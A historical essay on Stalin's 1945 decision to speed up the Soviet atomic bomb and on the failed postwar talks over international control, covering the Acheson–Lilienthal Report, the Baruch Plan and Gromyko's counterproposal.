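English translations of these notes differ on whether Stalin wanted speed. In the version that the Cold War International History Project printed in 1994, he says it is not necessary to work quickly. In the later translation he tells Kurchatov to work "quickly in the crude basic manner", which fits the remark about the locomotive much better.

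The United Nations had voted to set up the UNAEC the day before this meeting. The Cold War International History Project takes the timing as a sign that Stalin had little faith in the coming talks. That is probably right, although a government that hoped for an agreement might also have kept building until it reached one.

### Uranium and labour

In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from. Soviet miners had produced two tons in 1944 and seven in 1945, and the first experimental reactor alone would need nearly fifty. That May, Khariton and a colleague had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that the find had saved a year in building the reactor. In Chernyshev's version of the remark it saved several years, so these recollections are not reliable for exact figures.

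The Americans were trying to keep uranium out of Soviet hands. In 1945 their troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was to be in the Soviet zone, and their aircraft bombed a plant north of Berlin that had made uranium metal. Soviet intelligence knew about both. Groves claimed in December that the United States controlled some 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. But he had assumed that ore was scarce, and Soviet geologists found it once they searched seriously. The largest early source was the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany, where they discovered large deposits in 1946. By 1949 about 73 per cent of the Soviet Union's accumulated uranium had come from Germany and Czechoslovakia, according to Chernyshev, and its supply that year was 86 per cent of the American supply.

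Chernyshev concludes that an earlier crash programme would hardly have produced a bomb sooner, because there was no uranium for it. This is only partly convincing. Nobody had found much uranium because looking for it had not been a priority, though the best deposits did lie in territory the Red Army reached only at the end of the war.

The original plan was to test a bomb in 1947. Kurchatov started the experimental reactor on 25 December 1946, and the first reactor for producing plutonium reached full power in the Urals in June 1948. A plant for extracting the plutonium opened that December, and the bomb exploded on 29 August 1949 with a force of about 20 kilotons. At the end of that year the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the Nagasaki type.

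Some 45,000 people, many of them prisoners, built the plutonium complex. Chernyshev writes that hundreds of people, half of them girls and young women, received very high doses of radiation while producing the plutonium. He puts the project's whole workforce in 1951 at 63,208, while Holloway, also using official figures, puts it at more than 600,000. Holloway's total includes about 200,000 people in Eastern Europe, most of them mining uranium in East Germany, more than 100,000 prospectors and miners in the Soviet Union, and over 200,000 construction workers. Chernyshev probably counts only the project's own staff. Even by his count, the project had grown more than sixtyfold since early 1945, in a country that had lost some 27 million people in the war.

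### Pressure more than attack

Russian accounts often present the decree as a response to the danger of an American attack. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that Soviet leaders found it obvious that their country would probably be the next target, but they cite no document from August 1945 to support this. Chernyshev points to an American plan to bomb twenty Soviet cities, but the Americans drew it up in the autumn, too late to have influenced a decision in August.

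Stalin began to demobilize his army and convert arms factories to civilian work in May and June 1945 and continued through 1946 and 1947, which suggests that he did not expect to be bombed soon. From this and other evidence, Holloway concluded that Stalin's immediate fear was atomic diplomacy. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, he wrote that Stalin was afraid the United States would use its monopoly to impose a postwar settlement. Holloway's direct evidence for this fear is something Stalin told Gromyko, so it depends partly on Gromyko's memory, and Holloway himself warned in 1994 that Gromyko's memoirs "must be treated with caution". The demobilization and the cables in which Stalin told Molotov not to yield at the London conference are firmer evidence.

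In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway explains that Soviet leaders expected Japan to lose soon anyway and saw the bombing of Hiroshima as a cunning move to deprive them of their gains in the Far East and make them more compliant in Europe. Stalin decided to be more difficult, since any concession might suggest that American pressure was working and invite further demands.

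Stalin signed the decree during a dispute with Truman over Hokkaido, Japan's northern island. On 16 August he asked Truman to let Soviet troops occupy the northern part of it. Truman refused on 18 August and asked for an air base in the Kuril Islands, which the Allies had promised to the Soviet Union. Stalin was angry enough to cross out the word "President" before Truman's name on the letter. He signed the decree on 20 August and called off the planned landing on Hokkaido on 22 August. Radchenko thinks Stalin gave way because he still hoped for cooperation and did not want to endanger what the Allies had granted him at Yalta, not because the bomb frightened him. The refusal may have confirmed Stalin's suspicions, but the decree was a detailed plan for a new branch of government, so officials had probably started drafting it before Truman's letter arrived.

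Meanwhile Stalin played down the bomb's importance. In November 1945 he told Władysław Gomułka, the Polish Communist leader, that armies, not atomic bombs, decided wars. His ambassador in Tokyo had reported from Hiroshima and Nagasaki that the Japanese press was exaggerating the damage. In September 1946 Stalin told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. Radchenko concludes that Stalin wanted the bomb mainly as a symbol of great-power status and was much less impressed by its military value.

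Stalin may have been bluffing when he belittled the bomb in conversation, but he may also have meant what he said. The American stockpile was tiny, and a few bombs would not have stopped the Red Army. If he thought the main danger was that the bomb would frighten other governments, it made sense to play it down while building one as fast as he could.

### Did the monopoly force the decision?

The timing of the decree is the best evidence that the monopoly forced Stalin to act. In May, the month Germany surrendered, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more people, which counts against the main alternative explanation, that peace freed workers and factories for other projects. Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb in June gave the project much better information and may have made a larger effort more attractive, but Stalin did not order one until after the Americans had shown that the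 bomb worked and used it to destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Holloway dates the crash programme to this shock, and the documents from before and after it support him.

The monopoly explains less about why Stalin first wanted a bomb. He started the project in 1942, when nobody had one and Germany was the enemy. The monopoly left him without a nuclear-armed ally to protect him, but he was sending soldiers home, which suggests he did not feel in immediate danger.

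If the American monopoly was the decisive reason for Stalin's order, an offer made before Hiroshima could have helped only by promising to end that monopoly. Telling Stalin about the project, as Bohr proposed as a first step, would still have left the United States with the only bombs. Stalin would have needed either a bomb of his own or convincing evidence that the Americans were giving theirs up, and no American official was proposing to offer him either.

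### Did American secrecy and conduct harden it?

By August Stalin had reasons to distrust his allies. His spies had told him that they had hidden their work on the bomb from him for years, and he knew they were taking uranium out of his reach. At Potsdam, Truman told him that the United States had a new weapon but did not say what it was. Two weeks later the Americans used it on Japan, which the Soviet Union was about to attack. These events all came before the decree and may have led Stalin to see a threat where another ally would have seen only the end of the war.

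Stalin made his decision in August, before most of what historians call American atomic diplomacy. Byrnes's performance in London, the September cabinet debate and Truman's October statement that he would keep the technical secrets therefore cannot have caused it. Milder treatment did not slow him down either. Byrnes was preparing to bring a proposal for international control to Moscow when, on 1 December, Stalin's government ordered the construction of a plutonium complex and an enrichment plant. A month after accepting most of that proposal, Stalin told Kurchatov to hurry. American conduct may have hardened Stalin's diplomacy more than it affected his bomb programme, because he already wanted a bomb as soon as possible.

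The case for Bohr's proposal is strongest if secrecy was the real problem. An honest disclosure to the Soviets in 1944 might have made Hiroshima look less like a threat and preserved a chance to discuss control before both sides had committed themselves. But for much of the war Stalin had suspected his allies of plotting against him, and he could easily have taken a disclosure without details as a trick or a boast. Even if he had received it well, disclosure would probably have done more to improve the later talks than to delay the Soviet bomb.

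### Would he have built it anyway?

Stalin also had longer-term reasons to want the bomb. He told the Chinese foreign minister, T. V. Soong, in July 1945 that Germany and Japan would rise again. In a speech in February 1946 he said that the country needed at least three five-year plans to prepare for "all contingencies". He expected capitalism to produce another world war eventually, and he was investing in rockets, radar and jet engines as well as atomic energy. Given these plans, he would not have ignored the most destructive weapon ever made, whatever the United States did.

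The slow start is harder to reconcile with this view. Stalin's government did not use the MAUD report for months and left Kurchatov struggling with a tiny staff until the war in Europe ended. The war explains much of this, and doubts that a bomb would work probably explain some of the rest. Stalin might well have built a bomb without Hiroshima, but there is no evidence that he would have ordered a crash programme in 1945.

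Gromyko, who led the Soviet side in the UNAEC talks, thought that no agreement could have stopped Stalin from building the bomb. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes him as sure that Stalin would never have abandoned "the creation of his own atomic bomb". Gromyko knew Stalin's policy from the inside, but he was looking back after forty years, and the quotation comes from a book his son published in 2009, two decades after Gromyko died. One reason Gromyko gave was that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons. That reason covers what Stalin would do if the Americans kept their bombs, but leaves open what he would have done if they had been willing to scrap them.

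Holloway reaches a similar judgement about the later talks, and he doesn't rely on Gromyko alone. According to Peierls, Holloway's research suggests that Stalin strongly suspected international control was a way to make the American monopoly permanent, and that he would have rejected the American plan of 1946 even without the clauses he found most offensive. The Wilson Center's documents from that autumn show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but not that they wanted an agreement.

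The evidence is strongest for a combination of these explanations. Stalin wanted a bomb before the monopoly existed, and Hiroshima made getting one urgent. American secrecy made him more suspicious, but he would probably have gone ahead without it. If so, an offer made before August 1945 would have had one advantage over Stimson's, because Stalin had much less to give up then. In June he had a laboratory, almost no uranium and no reactor. But he would have had to trust the Americans to stop too, when they were weeks away from testing a bomb.

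## The Acheson–Lilienthal Report: international ownership in place of inspection

By the end of 1945 the American government had promised to seek international control, but it had little more than Bush's three stages to put before the United Nations. On 7 January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Acheson to prepare the American position. The other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war. The committee appointed five consultants to study the technical facts. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. The others were Oppenheimer and three company executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of the chemical firm Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric.

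The consultants worked on little besides the report for seven weeks. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, recalled that they had begun with very different views and had expected only to list several options and their drawbacks. Within a month they agreed on the essentials of a single plan. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist among them, and Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory, calls him the report's primary author. The State Department released the report on 28 March as a basis for discussion, not as American policy.

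### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

The consultants unanimously rejected the idea they began with, which was the obvious plan in 1946: every country would promise not to make bombs, and inspectors would check that it kept its word.

Atomic power and atomic bombs require many of the same steps. A country pursuing either one mines uranium, refines it, and enriches it or irradiates it in a reactor, and a power reactor that burns natural uranium also makes plutonium. A treaty that banned only weapons would leave all of this legal. An inspector at a reactor would see lawful activity whatever the government meant to do with the plutonium, so to detect a violation he would have to discover the government's intentions or catch it removing material.

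Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single gaseous diffusion enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments and accounts, question staff of any rank, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that inspectors could keep up with the science, since nobody can look for a factory that works on a principle he has never heard of. They thought good scientists would not want a job policing other people's work, and expected it to attract the sort of man who had once joined the Prohibition squads.

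The Acheson–Lilienthal Report objected to relying on inspection mainly on political grounds. If rival countries each owned plants they could convert to making weapons, each would suspect the others, and that suspicion would be a strong reason to start a secret programme. This is the security dilemma that Jervis later described. Inspectors would have to be good enough to remove each government's fear of being cheated, which is much harder than catching most cheats.

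The consultants overstated their case when they called the outlook hopeless as long as countries ran such plants themselves. Most countries with reactors have since accepted inspection of plants they own and have not built bombs, though many had little interest in having them. The consultants also kept some inspection in their plan. According to Wu (1972) in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Conant and Groves complained that a draft still played down the need for inspectors.

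### Owning the dangerous steps

The consultants proposed taking the ambiguous activities out of national hands and giving them to an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority. They relied on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. A reactor can turn thorium into an explosive material, but only if it has uranium to start with. Summerscales quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein's point that no amount of knowledge could produce a bomb without raw uranium. Control could therefore rest on the need for uranium, which would outlast secrecy.

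Ownership also changed what inspectors had to look for. If only the Authority may mine uranium, a mine run by anyone else is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". They argued that it is far easier to find a prohibited operation than to tell whether a lawful one is serving an unlawful purpose.

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an activity counts as dangerous if it solves one of the three main problems of making a bomb, either as it stands or after small alterations. These problems are getting the raw material, producing enough fissile material of the right quality, and turning that material into a weapon. The consultants divided the field as follows:

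| Activity | Who may do it | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, less strictly, thorium | The Authority only | Anyone else's mine is a violation |
| Enriching uranium; making and extracting plutonium | The Authority only | Anyone else's plant is a violation |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only | Anyone else's research is a violation |
| Power reactors that burn "denatured" fuel | Countries and companies | Licence, leased fuel, approved design, frequent visits |
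| Small research reactors | Countries and companies | Licence, leased fuel, occasional visits |
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and science | Anyone | None on grounds of safety |

The Authority would own all the fuel and lease it out. Before it licensed a power reactor, its engineers would check that the owner could not secretly add uranium to breed plutonium. They might, for instance, require iron or lead parts that nobody could remove. The same engineers would later inspect the reactor when they visited to give technical advice. If the Authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court of Justice, which could ask the government to let the Authority's staff in.

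The consultants did not want the Authority to run everything. They thought a complete monopoly would be hard to live under, and that governments might in time turn against the whole scheme. But they wanted it to research weapons, because otherwise a cheat might understand new kinds of bomb better than the people trying to stop him.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report admitted that a determined government could hide a single operation, but judged that it could not hide the whole effort from mine to bomb. One reason was that geologists believed rich uranium deposits occurred only in special conditions, which limited the area to search. Searls, a mining engineer who advised the American delegation in the summer of 1946, doubted that anyone could manage all the sources. Wu notes that prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it at the time, and Summerscales concludes that by the 1950s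 controlling the mines was no longer workable. This removed the plan's first barrier, but a government with a secret mine would still have needed a reactor or an enrichment plant, which is much harder to hide.

### If a state seized a plant

Because the Authority's plants had to be located in some country, the consultants wanted the charter to distribute the plants and stocks of material so that no country gained a large advantage. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledges that, with all the important plants in the United States, other countries could rely only on American goodwill or on secret programmes of their own. Seven months after Stalin ordered his crash programme, an official American publication thus acknowledged that the monopoly gave a rival a reason to build the bomb.

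Suppose the plan is in full operation and a government sends troops into the Authority's plutonium works on its territory. The consultants expected any United Nations guard to be little more than a token, so the Authority cannot stop them. The government now holds reactors, a plant for extracting plutonium and whatever material is on the site. The Authority has kept that stock as small as it economically can and has denatured or diluted as much of it as possible. The government has no bombs and no lawful factory for making them, so it must still run the reactors to produce plutonium fit for weapons, extract it and build the bombs.

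The consultants estimated that the nation would need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to have an important influence on a war. If it took the fuel from a licensed power reactor instead, it would have to shut the reactor down, remove the radioactive products from the fuel, undo the denaturing and build a weapons plant. That might take two or three years and yield only a small number of bombs.

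Other governments would know about the seizure at once. They could threaten the offender, attack it, or take over the Authority's plants on their own soil and start making bombs too. If they began a month after the seizure, they would finish about a month behind. A government that could foresee this would have little to gain from seizing the plant. Wu reports that Acheson and Conant saw the plan mainly as a warning device.

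The weakness in this reasoning is that the year is the time needed to make a militarily important number of bombs. The consultants gave no figure for the first bomb, which might come much sooner, especially if the government had secretly prepared the design, explosives and fuses before seizing a plant. The other governments would also have to act quickly, and a small country with no plant of its own would have to hope that a larger one would act for it.

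Even so, the arrangement directly addressed the danger Jervis thought mattered most, the harm from misplaced trust, because a government that had trusted a cheat would usually have months to recover. It also offered Moscow plants on Soviet soil and an end to the American lead in making fissile material, which no earlier American proposal had done.

### The trouble with denaturing

Denaturing fissile material means mixing in another isotope of the same element, which spoils the material for a bomb but leaves it usable in a reactor. To remove the added isotope, a violator would need a separation plant like the ones in Tennessee, but smaller. The consultants gave few details for reasons of secrecy. Time magazine called the claim about denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report.

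Groves then gathered twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, to correct the public's impression. The Department of State published their statement on 9 April as *State Department response to questions of atomic material* (1946). The scientists estimated that a country would probably need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but only some months if it already had the plants. They therefore thought it unwise to count on even one year unless other countries could be reasonably sure that no hidden plants existed. They also said that some denatured materials would still explode, though much less effectively, and that denaturing alone could not remove the danger of atomic war.

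Wu wrote in 1972 that nobody had yet demonstrated denaturing in practice. That judgement fits plutonium better than uranium. Uranium-235 diluted with enough uranium-238 will not make a bomb unless someone enriches it again. But the unwanted plutonium isotopes that build up in reactor fuel only make a bomb harder to design and do not prevent it from exploding. The United States detonated a bomb made of reactor-grade plutonium in a 1962 test.

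This mistake affected a large part of the design. The consultants expected licensed reactors to supply about half of all atomic power, some of it from plutonium. If plutonium could not be made safe, those reactors counted as dangerous, and the Authority would have moved closer to the complete monopoly its designers wanted to avoid. The stocks in a seized plant would also have been closer to usable bombs, shortening the warning time.

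### What the Soviet Union would have had to open

The consultants thought their plan would intrude on countries less than inspection alone would. But the Authority's geologists would need access to wide areas of each country, and the right to return to any region when new knowledge made it worth another look. Foreigners would also run mines and plants inside the Soviet Union. A few months earlier, Byrnes had complained that American representatives could hardly get around in Romania.

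McCloy suggested that the plan might change Russia's closed society. Acheson discouraged him, saying that talks on atomic energy could not settle the basic political quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union. Wu found that the two groups said very little about what the Soviet Union would need in order to accept the plan. She quotes the historian Joseph Lieberman, who wrote that the consultants expected its adoption to cause a revolution in Russian society. Lieberman doubted that Moscow would find this attractive in exchange for a share in atomic development.

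The order of the steps made the plan harder for the Soviet Union to accept. The consultants insisted that the Authority first survey and take control of raw materials, because everything else depended on that. The Soviet Union would have had to show foreigners its territory, and how little uranium it had, while the United States still had the only bombs. The Soviet government used secrecy to hide its weakness, so this was a military risk as well as an affront.

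### No date for the American bombs

The consultants wrote almost nothing in their first draft about how the United States would give up its lead. Acheson's committee insisted on a section on doing so in stages. Bush pointed out that the American army was going home while the Soviet Union kept its large forces, so giving up the monopoly in one step would leave Moscow stronger. Acheson wanted to see other countries cooperate in each phase before the next one began. According to Wu, the consultants feared that a schedule would imply distrust and make the plan look American, but wrote the section because they expected someone else to write it if they refused.

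The Acheson–Lilienthal Report assured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would still be in a favourable position, with its plants on its own soil. In a covering letter, which Soviet officials could read along with the report, Acheson's committee added that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when it proposed the Authority or when the Authority began work, though it would have to stop "at some stage".

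The consultants had anticipated this difficulty. They wrote that the timing of the steps would affect whether countries accepted the plan but not whether it worked once accepted, so negotiators could settle the timing later. This was a reasonable division of labour, but it did not solve Fearon's commitment problem, because Moscow would still have to admit the surveyors first in return for a promise with no date. As a partial remedy, the consultants mentioned tying a step to an event, such as the Authority certifying that it controlled the world's raw materials. With such a rule for the bombs, Stalin would have known exactly what he had to do to end the monopoly, but nobody on either body wrote one.

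They had domestic reasons for leaving it out. Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian whom Summerscales quotes, says Americans did not much mind the idea of controlling uranium, but giving up the stockpile was controversial and Truman was not really in favour of it. Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman had picked to present the American plan, would now choose the terms.

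## The Baruch Plan, the Soviet counterproposal and the failure of the talks, 1946–1948

Baruch was 75 and had advised presidents since the First World War. He did not want to be a "messenger boy" for a report that others had written and the State Department had already published, and he was satisfied only after Truman and Byrnes agreed to consider his views. He chose financiers for most of his delegation. Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to go on working under him, partly so that they could object openly. The Senate trusted him more. According to Wu, the chairman of its Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once Baruch stated in writing that there would be no treaty or disclosures without safeguards.

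### What Baruch changed

Baruch first wanted to negotiate about all weapons, because he thought only general disarmament could make anyone safe. Byrnes told him this would be a serious mistake, so Baruch kept to atomic energy and tried to make the system as secure as he could. He thought the Acheson–Lilienthal plan offered only a warning, perhaps of as little as three months, so he wanted fixed penalties for cheating and no Security Council veto to protect violators. Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues all opposed this and argued that nobody could provide absolute security.

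Truman sided with Baruch. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* traces his decision to his belief that Stimson, who was secretary of state when Japan invaded Manchuria, could have prevented the Second World War if he had been able to threaten force.

Baruch presented the American plan to the UNAEC on 14 June 1946. The plan kept the Atomic Development Authority, which would run or own all dangerous atomic activities. He promised "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for five offences: having or using an illegal bomb, having or separating material for one, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. He justified the ban on vetoes by the need for speed. A government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, he said, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

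Baruch also gave private mining a larger role. He preferred that the Authority license mining companies rather than own the mines, so he proposed to put uranium and thorium under its "dominion", a word that left the form of control open. Under a later American memorandum, the Authority would own all the uranium and thorium that miners produced, but countries and companies would do the mining. This weakened the consultants' "red light", because a mine run by someone other than the Authority would no longer be a violation in itself, and inspectors would again have to keep track of the ore.

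Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch made these changes to look like the author of the plan, to reduce the risk to the United States if it failed, and to protect private business. They also stress his insistence on an early survey of Soviet resources, but he inherited that idea from the consultants, who had made a survey of raw materials the Authority's first task.

Baruch's more important decision was when the United States would give up its bombs, which the consultants had left to the negotiators. The country would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the whole control system was working and the punishments were in place. Baruch said the United States would yield control of its atomic activities in stages, but he tied no reduction in bombs to any stage before the end. Some later accounts, including *The Manhattan Project*, nonetheless describe the United States as offering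 to reduce its arsenal stage by stage.

### The quarrel over the veto

The veto clause attracted the most attention, though it probably mattered less than the date for giving up the bombs. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates warmly approved of the speech in public but called the clause "unrealistic" in private. The United States had itself insisted on a veto in the United Nations Charter, because the administration would not let other countries send American troops to war.

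Punishing a great power would have meant fighting it, whatever the voting rules, so Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value. The American delegation came close to admitting this in a July memorandum. The delegation noted that the Charter already allowed countries to defend themselves against armed attack without the Council's permission, and suggested that the treaty might define some preparations for atomic war as an attack. Under that definition, a Soviet veto could not have stopped the United States from acting.

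The veto mattered more to Moscow as political protection against the American majority in the United Nations. Wu cites Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on arms control at the State Department and later wrote a history of the talks. Bechhoefer thought Soviet leaders saw Baruch's clause as an attack on the basis of the postwar settlement. The clause also let them oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", by defending the Charter instead of explaining what kind of inspection they would accept.

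### Gromyko's proposal

Gromyko answered on 19 June without discussing most of Baruch's plan. In Gromyko (1946), *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, the Soviet Union proposed that all parties promise never to make or use atomic weapons and that they destroy their stocks, finished or unfinished, within three months. A press report of 21 June, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, adds that the parties would have six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violators. A second proposal would have set up two committees, one to arrange the exchange of scientific information and the other to study how to enforce the ban. The Security Council veto would remain in place.

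The draft did not provide for inspection. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called it "thoroughly disingenuous" (Smith 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). He thought it was meant to seize moral leadership and draw attention away from inspection. In response, he suggested offering talks on the control of all weapons, which was close to the idea Byrnes had refused to let Baruch pursue.

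Gromyko spent July defending the proposal. He asked why countries should stockpile atomic weapons if they all agreed that atomic energy should serve only peaceful ends, according to another press report, *Soviet's Proposal*, and he said that each country should punish violators within its own borders. At the end of the month he told a private meeting that the Security Council could also impose sanctions. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he also said the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated, because only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. This argument was circular, since countries that could count on each other to cooperate would hardly have needed a treaty.

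### Who had to go first

Each government wanted the other to take its riskiest step first. Neither published a full timetable, so the American stages in this table follow the order in Baruch's speech and the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, and the Soviet stages follow Gromyko's two proposals.

| Plan and stage | What each side has given up | What each side has revealed | Where each side stands if the talks collapse here |
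|---|---|---|---|
| American 1: the treaty takes effect and the Authority starts work | Both: the veto over punishment | US: the information the Authority needs to begin. USSR: any such information it has | US: still has its monopoly. USSR: has lost little |
| American 2: the Authority surveys and controls raw materials | Both: free use of their uranium and thorium | US: its ore. USSR: its ore and much of its closed territory | US: has bombs, plants and a better idea of where the USSR is weak. USSR: has no bomb and less secrecy |
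| American 3: the Authority takes over plants and builds new ones in other countries | US: its plants. USSR: its bomb programme | US: how to make fissile material. USSR: its laboratories and plants | US: has bombs and can retake the plants on its soil. USSR: can seize any Authority plant on its soil, but has no bombs |
| American 4: the whole system works | US: its bombs. USSR: nothing more | US: how to make bombs, to the Authority | Both: could seize plants and start building. US: has more experience |
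| Soviet 1: the ban takes effect | Both: the right to make or use bombs | Neither: anything | US: still has its bombs. USSR: has made a promise that nobody can check |
| Soviet 2: three months later | US: its bombs. USSR: nothing more, as it has none | Neither: anything that inspectors could confirm | US: has plants and experience but no bombs. USSR: has the larger army and perhaps a secret programme |
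| Soviet 3: six months after the ban | Both: legal protection for their own violators | Neither: anything beyond the text of its laws | The same as at the previous stage |
| Soviet 4: committees work out scientific exchange and control | Both: whatever they agree to, subject to the veto | US: more of its science. USSR: what it chooses to show | US: has no bombs and no assurance of inspection. USSR: has gained knowledge and kept its secrecy |

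The Soviet Union would have been most exposed at the second stage of the American plan, the survey. Zaidi and Dafoe call this order of steps a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have stopped there with little loss to themselves. A survey good enough to reassure Washington might also have helped the American air force choose targets. Later arms control theorists modeled this dilemma formally.

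Henry Wallace made much the same objection in a letter to Truman in July 1946. He wrote that the Russians held only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

Under Gromyko's plan the United States would have been most exposed after three months, when it would have destroyed its bombs but still had to negotiate about inspection. It would have had to trust the Soviet Union, a closed country, not to build any. Even Soviet delegates recognized that nobody could guarantee this second agreement. The United States had also discharged nearly seven million soldiers by April 1946, which created the imbalance Bush had warned about.

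The Americans would still have kept their plants and their experience, and Gromyko's draft did not settle what would happen to the fissile material inside the bombs. If they had kept that too, they could have built new bombs long before the Soviet Union built its first. Without inspectors, Moscow could not even have verified that the Americans had destroyed the old ones. Gromyko's plan would therefore have given Stalin less military security than it seemed to, though it would have made an American atomic threat much harder to justify.

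Each plan was thus hardest on the side that would be weaker in the weapons that remained, so both sides faced Fearon's commitment problem. A fairer sequence might have had the Americans halt production when the survey began and put their bombs under seal when the Authority took control of Soviet mines. Neither delegation proposed such an exchange.

### From Bikini to the first vote

The United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini, a Pacific atoll, on 1 and 25 July 1946 to test their effect on warships. The first test came 17 days after Baruch's speech. Wu thinks the tests may well have made Moscow doubt American pledges, but they cannot explain the Soviet counterproposal, which Gromyko had made 12 days before the first test. The tests also broke no American promise, because Baruch's plan allowed the United States to keep making and testing bombs until the system was complete.

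Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. Baruch's delegation circulated three memoranda that month without specifying when the United States would give up its bombs. Congress then forbade any exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until it declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. A treaty would have overridden this law, but foreign governments could see the law as one more condition.

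In late July Gromyko rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The delegates turned to their scientists, who reported in early October that they found no scientific reason to think effective control impossible. The scientists deliberately left politics out of their report. The Soviet member added that these conclusions were "hypothetical and conditional", since most of the information came from American publications.

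On 12 October the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, the Soviet delegation's scientific adviser, wrote to Molotov and Beria, urging them to give up their "passive defense" and take a more active part. He thought the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Holloway, in his article for the Wilson Center, doubts that the timing was a coincidence.

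Stalin supervised Soviet policy by cable from Sochi that autumn. On 27 October Molotov, in New York, sent him a four-point proposal for general arms reduction, with a ban on atomic weapons as its most urgent aim. Molotov presented it to the General Assembly two days later and warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else".

American delegates complained that the four points did not mention control. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin to approve a fifth, which would create permanent international control within the framework of the Security Council, with special bodies for inspection. Stalin agreed on 9 November. He wanted separate bodies for atomic energy and other arms because he expected control of the latter to be temporary.

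The Soviet Union had now accepted inspection in principle, and in early December Molotov added that the veto would not apply to the inspectors' daily work. He also agreed with the Americans on a general disarmament resolution. Stalin accepted an American draft as its basis on 3 December, with changes to the wording, and a General Assembly committee adopted the resolution unanimously on 14 December. It was much easier to accept than either atomic plan because it committed nobody to a particular step.

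Baruch did not use Molotov's concession to reopen the bargaining. In a conversation on 8 November recorded by Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, Acheson agreed that there was no advantage in raising the easy questions first and that they should begin with the fundamentals of control (Lindsay 1946, *Memorandum of Conversation*). Five days later the commission decided to report to the Security Council by the end of the year. Baruch submitted his text for the report on 5 December, and Gromyko forwarded it to Moscow (Gromyko 1946, *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*).

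Stalin received at least one other approach. On 20 November, Vladimir Dekanozov, a deputy foreign minister, told him that Ambassador Smith had spoken of Truman's interest in atomic control and wanted a meeting when Stalin returned to Moscow (Dekanozov, 1946).

On 30 December the UNAEC approved the report, which contained the main features of the American plan, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote took place in the commission, which had twelve members and no veto, not in the Security Council, as Zaidi and Dafoe state. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* (1946) lists the ten as the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands, and notes that the report then had to go to the Council. Baruch resigned in January. Truman (1947), in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the vote a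 tribute to the fairness of the proposal. The vote also showed how much influence the United States had in the United Nations, but it did not win over the Soviet Union, whose consent mattered most.

### Two more years of talks

In March 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council that countries must destroy their bombs and stop making them before they signed a treaty on control, according to the press report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. He called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let the Authority interfere in a country's internal affairs. The Council sent the matter back to the commission.

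The Soviet delegation had by then proposed twelve amendments to the first report. In one, it suggested that the control body might decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bechhoefer thought the Americans should have asked which cases Moscow had in mind, since this would have moved the argument from the veto to the control body's powers, a less sensitive subject. Baruch had already left, so the fault for missing this opening lay with his successors, though Wu blames him.

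Another amendment led to a long argument about what "destruction" meant. The Americans wanted to take the bombs apart and control the fissile material, which was the real danger. The Soviet delegates refused to discuss control separately from destruction, and the commission could not agree on a definition.

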